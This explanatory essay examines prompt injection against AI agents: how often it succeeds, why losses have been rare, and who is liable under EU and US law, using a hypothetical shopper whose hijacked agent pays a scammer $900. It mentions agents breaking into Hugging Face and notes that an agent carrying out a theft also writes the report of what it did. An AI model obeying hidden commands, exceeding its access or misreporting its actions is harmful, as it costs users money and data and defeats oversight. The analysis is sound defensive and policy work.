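A public record of 20 thefts could result from 1,000 exposures, if 2% succeeded and every success came to light. It could also result from 10 million exposures, if 0.02% succeeded and 1% of the successes came to light. In the second case the models are a hundred times harder to fool, but there are 2,000 victims instead of 20.

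Developers' tests give some idea of p, and studies of web pages may eventually give some idea of H, but d is the hardest to estimate. A company usually learns that a password was stolen when someone uses it, and may then be unable to tell whether the thief got it from a poisoned package, a fake login page or an agent that read a malicious email. Injections are also unusually easy to hide from the victim, because the agent that carries out the theft also writes the report of what it did.

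Claims about losses also need caution, because they can overstate the harm. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, published by the small news site The CyberSec Guru, says the Trivy campaign exposed credentials at thousands of organisations. That may be true, but the attackers may not have used all of them, and companies that replaced their credentials in time lost little beyond the effort.

### Why there has been no recognised catastrophe

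The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and nobody has yet traced a widely recognised catastrophe to it. Two of the most serious incidents involving agents in 2026 had other causes. The LiteLLM attackers used stolen credentials, and no outside attacker directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

One explanation is that the danger is smaller than security researchers think. OWASP's count of incidents is consistent with that, since injection would have fallen outside the top ten. So is the behaviour of TeamPCP, a capable group that chose a target at the centre of the AI industry and used conventional malicious code to steal the credentials it wanted. In the one attack where hackerbot-claw relied on fooling a model, the model refused. Researchers' demonstrations can also mislead, because they need to work only once, on a set-up the researcher has arranged, whereas a criminal's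 attack has to work on strangers often enough to make money.

The other explanation is that criminals haven't needed injection, because older methods still work well. One of LiteLLM's build jobs had access to more than 230 secrets. A single set of stolen credentials then let the attackers put their own code into 119,000 downloads, and this code ran every time without depending on a model to follow instructions. An injection would have had to reach an agent with useful permissions, suit whatever task the agent was doing, and get past the model's training and any filters. Criminals would therefore have good reason to choose the older methods even if many agents were vulnerable to injection.

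On this account, the quiet won't last. SQL injection also had a quiet early period. If more developers pin the versions they use and give up long-lived tokens, the older route will become harder to use, while agents are becoming more worthwhile targets. OpenAI extended its always-on agents to the $20 plan only in December 2026, so the record covers very little of the kind of use companies now sell.

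This explanation could account for any period with few losses, however long, so it is more useful when it makes a prediction. If attackers haven't needed injection, losses should rise as more agents handle payments and private mail, and they should rise fastest where ordinary theft has become difficult. If tens of millions of people use such agents for a few years, with someone checking the logs, and losses remain rare, the warnings were exaggerated.

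For now, the second explanation fits the evidence somewhat better. EchoLeak and the flaws in ChatGPT, Claude Code and Cursor affected widely used products, and an attacker who found them first could have exploited them. The rogue Trivy extension is weak evidence for the same view, since its attacker could already run code on developers' machines but still thought it worth trying to use their agents. But the sceptics are probably right about the present, because someone whose password was stolen in 2026 was much more likely to have lost it to a malicious download or a fake login page than to a hijacked agent.

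## Who must answer for the risk that remains

Suppose a shopper asks her agent to buy running shoes, and a hidden command on a web page makes it pay $900 to a scammer. If nobody can find the scammer, the loss could fall on the shopper, her bank, the company that sold her the agent, or the developer of the agent's model (often the same company).

Under the four views of agent security, different people answer for the remaining risk. David C expects "those owning the risk", usually the organisation that deploys the system, to manage it. OpenAI's agents ask the user before they complete a purchase, so the user makes the final decision and may also bear the blame. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the main job of securing the agent to whoever builds the controls around the model. People who want agents to meet the same standard as aircraft would hold the maker responsible.

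For money, at least, there is a good economic argument for the maker. Take the earlier illustration in which a million agents a day read a hostile text and 0.2% of the attacks succeed, and suppose each success costs the victim $100. The yearly loss is

1,000,000 × 0.002 × $100 × 365 = $73 million

A $73 million loss spread over 100 million users is 73 cents each. Hardly anyone will spend time comparing agents to save 73 cents, but a developer who had to refund the full amount would spend $20 million a year to halve it. This assumes that victims notice their losses and claim refunds. Refunds also work badly for stolen documents, which have no market price.

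### How car makers became responsible

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model is in a similar position to a carmaker that buys its wheels from another company. Until 1916, an American injured by a faulty car usually couldn't sue its maker, because he had bought it from a dealer. That year, Donald MacPherson, who had been thrown from his Buick when a wheel collapsed, won his case in New York's highest court. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but the court held that Buick should have inspected it before selling the finished car.

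Lawsuits only compensate people after an accident, so Congress also imposed duties on carmakers. Since the 1960s, they have had to certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and since the 1970s they have had to repair safety defects free of charge. The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate car crashes as well as airliner crashes. Drivers are still responsible for speeding, but nobody expects them to inspect their wheel spokes. Requiring users to approve an agent's technical commands is rather like expecting drivers to do that inspection.

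### What European law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) contains the broadest duty to build software securely. It is binding and covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. The Act entered into force in December 2024 but applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and the design duties will apply from 11 December 2027.

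Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces those design duties. A product must have a level of security appropriate to its risks. Where applicable, it must also reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and with secure default settings.

It isn't clear whether an agent's general weakness to prompt injection counts as a known exploitable vulnerability. A literal reading might keep every current agent off the market. Regulators seem more likely to apply the phrase to specific flaws, such as the one that let Copilot leak data through image addresses, and to judge the general weakness by whether the maker's precautions match the risk. The rule on default settings is easier to apply. A coding agent that ships with its sandbox switched off would be hard to defend.

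The act also covers remote computing that a product depends on, so it should apply to a cloud model that runs a downloaded browser agent. It may not cover an agent that people use only through a website.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to describing the attack. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use or output by exploiting the systems' weaknesses, including through inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes. The duty is binding, but the EU has postponed it to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

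The sensitive uses include hiring, so Article 15 would cover the recruiter's scoring system that David C described. It probably wouldn't cover a shopping agent with access to its owner's money, because shopping isn't on the list.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets binding rules on compensation, treats software as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal publication, notes that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules. Under the directive, the change must generally be one the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and it must create or increase a danger. Routine retraining against injections might not qualify, but giving an agent the power to make payments could.

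A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Several provisions would help the victim of an injection:

- The maker's liability doesn't shrink because an outsider, such as the attacker, also helped to cause the damage.
- The maker can't escape liability to the victim through its terms of service.
- If the victim has a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's logs.
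- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect is likely, the court must presume it unless the maker shows otherwise.

A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence looks weak here, because prompt injection has been public knowledge since 2022. It also doesn't excuse a maker who knew of a defect but couldn't fix it.

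A better defence would be that the agent wasn't defective. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. OpenAI has said publicly that injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and a court could take such warnings to mean that nobody was entitled to expect an agent that can't be fooled. Or it could decide that a company that knew its agent could be fooled shouldn't have let it send $900 to a stranger.

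Europe also has a voluntary baseline, the technical specification TS 104 223 from the European standards body ETSI. It covers AI systems from design to retirement, and David C arranged his advice to match it. ETSI has since developed it into a European standard, EN 304 223. A court or customer could use either document to judge whether a developer took reasonable care, though neither provides for compensation.

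### What American rules require

Most American measures on AI security are voluntary. Through its Secure by Design programme, CISA has urged software makers since 2023 to take responsibility for their customers' security. Companies that sign the programme's pledge promise, among other things, to reduce whole classes of flaw, such as SQL injection. NIST, the US standards agency, has tested how easily attackers can hijack agents and asked the public for advice on securing them. Its guidance on the subject doesn't bind private companies.

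*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. The accord commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method.

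The controls are supposed to ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). That describes the agents that broke into Hugging Face better than the shopper's agent, which used only the access she had given it. The accord also says that turning its steps into law may make sense later. An executive order from June lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but developers can decline (Fortune, 2026).

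Illinois has gone further and is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, says the audit duty applies to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and that penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's safety and reporting duties, so passing an audit wouldn't mean that an agent resists injection.

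Congress is considering a stricter law, though it targets a different harm. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from a Republican and a Democratic senator. The bill could make the companies that build and run agents liable, even criminally, when those agents hack something.

### Who pays for the $900

None of these measures offers the shopper a reliable way to get her money back.

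| Rule | Status | What it would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding, design duties pending until December 2027 | Authorities could act against the maker, but she wouldn't get a direct refund |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, pending until December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably nothing, since her agent isn't high-risk |
| EU product liability directive | Binding for products marketed after 8 December 2026 | Probably nothing, since she lost only money |
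| ETSI baseline, CISA and NIST guidance | Voluntary, available now | It might help her show that the maker was careless |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | It gives her no right to compensation |
| Illinois audit law | Binding, pending until January 2027, audits from 2028 | Only the state's attorney general can enforce it |

The European Union's product liability directive doesn't cover her loss because it compensates only for death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. Its preamble excludes purely financial loss and breaches of privacy by themselves. If the hidden command had made the agent delete her family photographs, she might have had a claim. For the $900, or for stolen tax documents, she would have to rely on other law. A European shopper would probably start with her bank, and the dispute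 would be about whether she had consented to the payment.

In the United States, liability for an agent's payment depends on how the agent paid. Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from personal accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else starts "without actual authority" and that doesn't benefit the consumer (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). But it excludes transfers started by anyone to whom the consumer has given her card, code or other means of access. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) therefore says that a user who gives an agent her credentials is generally responsible for what follows, even if the agent does something she didn't intend, and calls the question "largely settled".

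Who must answer seems less settled when a stranger has hijacked the agent. The official commentary, *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, gives the example of a consumer who lets a family member use her card. If he overspends, he is making his own decision with a card she gave him. The stranger never had her credentials but got a program that did to act for him, much as the clerk did with the billing file.

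Dickinson Wright notes that a leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The shopper could argue that the swindler was using the agent when the payment went out. Her bank could reply that she gave her credentials to the agent's provider, whose software was able to make the payment and did. Goodwin doesn't discuss hijacked agents, and a court could accept either argument.

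She would be better off with a credit card. A payment by someone with apparent authority still counts as authorised, which arguably includes an agent that exceeds its instructions, but she can dispute a purchase that never arrived. Goodwin says the merchant bears the loss in practice. (If the merchant is the swindler and has disappeared, the company that processed his payments may be left with it.)

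A business would be worse off than either. If it has agreed with its bank on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the business is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorised it.

An agent may also choose the payment method. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, warns in *Agentic AI Payments* (January 2026) that agents looking for lower fees may send payments through newer systems, such as those based on stablecoins, which may offer less protection. A shopper could lose her right to dispute a purchase because her agent chose a method with a slightly lower fee.

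### The claim against the agent's provider

If the bank won't pay, the shopper can turn to the company that provides the agent. Goodwin says no statute settles such disputes, so courts would have to decide them case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Visa requires providers to verify the shopper's instructions, enforce the limits she set and keep records, but she can still sue a provider that follows these rules.

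A California law in force since January 2026 prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). But in a prompt injection case, the company would blame the attacker, and it isn't clear that the law would prevent that.

Some companies try to settle who is responsible in their contract terms. According to Dickinson Wright, one large AI provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A business might still avoid a limit on damages by proving gross negligence, and Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) predicts such claims. Lawyers quoted by PYMNTS say that contracts between a developer and the business that deploys its model don't bind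 consumers.

Consumers also accept terms, but these may not protect the provider either. *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (Hill, 2026) reports a senior New York enforcement attorney's warning that product liability claims might succeed despite them. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney thinks AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. A court could disagree with that opinion.

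Some providers might also have the duties of a bank. The CFPB, the federal agency for consumer finance, says Regulation E defines a financial institution to include any company that issues a means of access to an account and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers. An agent company that gave each user a payment card or wallet could fit that definition, but one that only entered the user's existing card number probably wouldn't.

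Under any legal theory, someone has to establish what happened. In *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, Wagner and Mushahwar expect disputes to depend on whether anyone can prove what the user authorised the agent to do. In the shopper's case, the best evidence is the full text the agent read, including the hidden command. The provider is likely to hold that record, and the page's owner may have deleted the command by the time the shopper complains. Without the record, her payment to the swindler looks like a purchase she authorised and now regrets.

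### The case against strict duties

Opponents of strict duties can point out that regulators have no agreed test to certify an agent against. Two companies' tests ranked GPT-5.6's three versions in opposite orders, so whether an agent met a legal limit on the attack success rate would depend heavily on who chose the attacks. Developers would also train their models to pass the official test. And if an inspector had to approve every new version, users would wait longer for security improvements as well as for new features.

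Large companies can also afford strict duties more easily than small ones. The product liability directive makes some allowance for this. It exempts free software developed outside a business, and it lets a small company that supplies a software component agree with the maker of the finished product that the maker won't recover its losses from the supplier. But a company that expects to pay for every successful attack may still refuse to sell an agent that can make payments, even to people who would accept the risk.

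The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new legislation may be unnecessary for now. It suggests that banks, merchants and AI companies write private rules, as the card networks did when they voluntarily promised that cardholders wouldn't pay for unauthorised purchases. Federal regulators have mostly left room for such rules. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that banking agencies spent the year excluding agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. New York may act on its own. *NY Probes Risks Of Agentic AI Use In Consumer Finance* (Hill, 2026) reports that the state's banking regulator opened an inquiry into financial agents in December.

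The bankers' own history counters much of this argument. Congress limited consumers' liability for unauthorised electronic payments in 1978, when the technology was about as new as agents are today. The association credits the law with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to cards. Congress only had to decide who would pay when a payment system failed, so it didn't need a test to prove one secure. A similar rule for hijacked agents could limit the user's loss and let each company choose between better security and more refunds.

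Private rules could do the same, but only if someone can enforce them. Visa can exclude a provider from its network, but that matters less if the agent can pay another way. Card networks also fund their protections with merchant fees, so an agent looking for the cheapest way to pay may choose one without those protections.

The lack of a test for models is a weaker objection to duties that don't require one. An inspector can check whether a sandbox is on by default, whether payments to new recipients have a limit, and whether the provider keeps usable logs, without measuring how often the model can be fooled. These checks would also help people a refund can't help, such as someone whose tax documents have been stolen.
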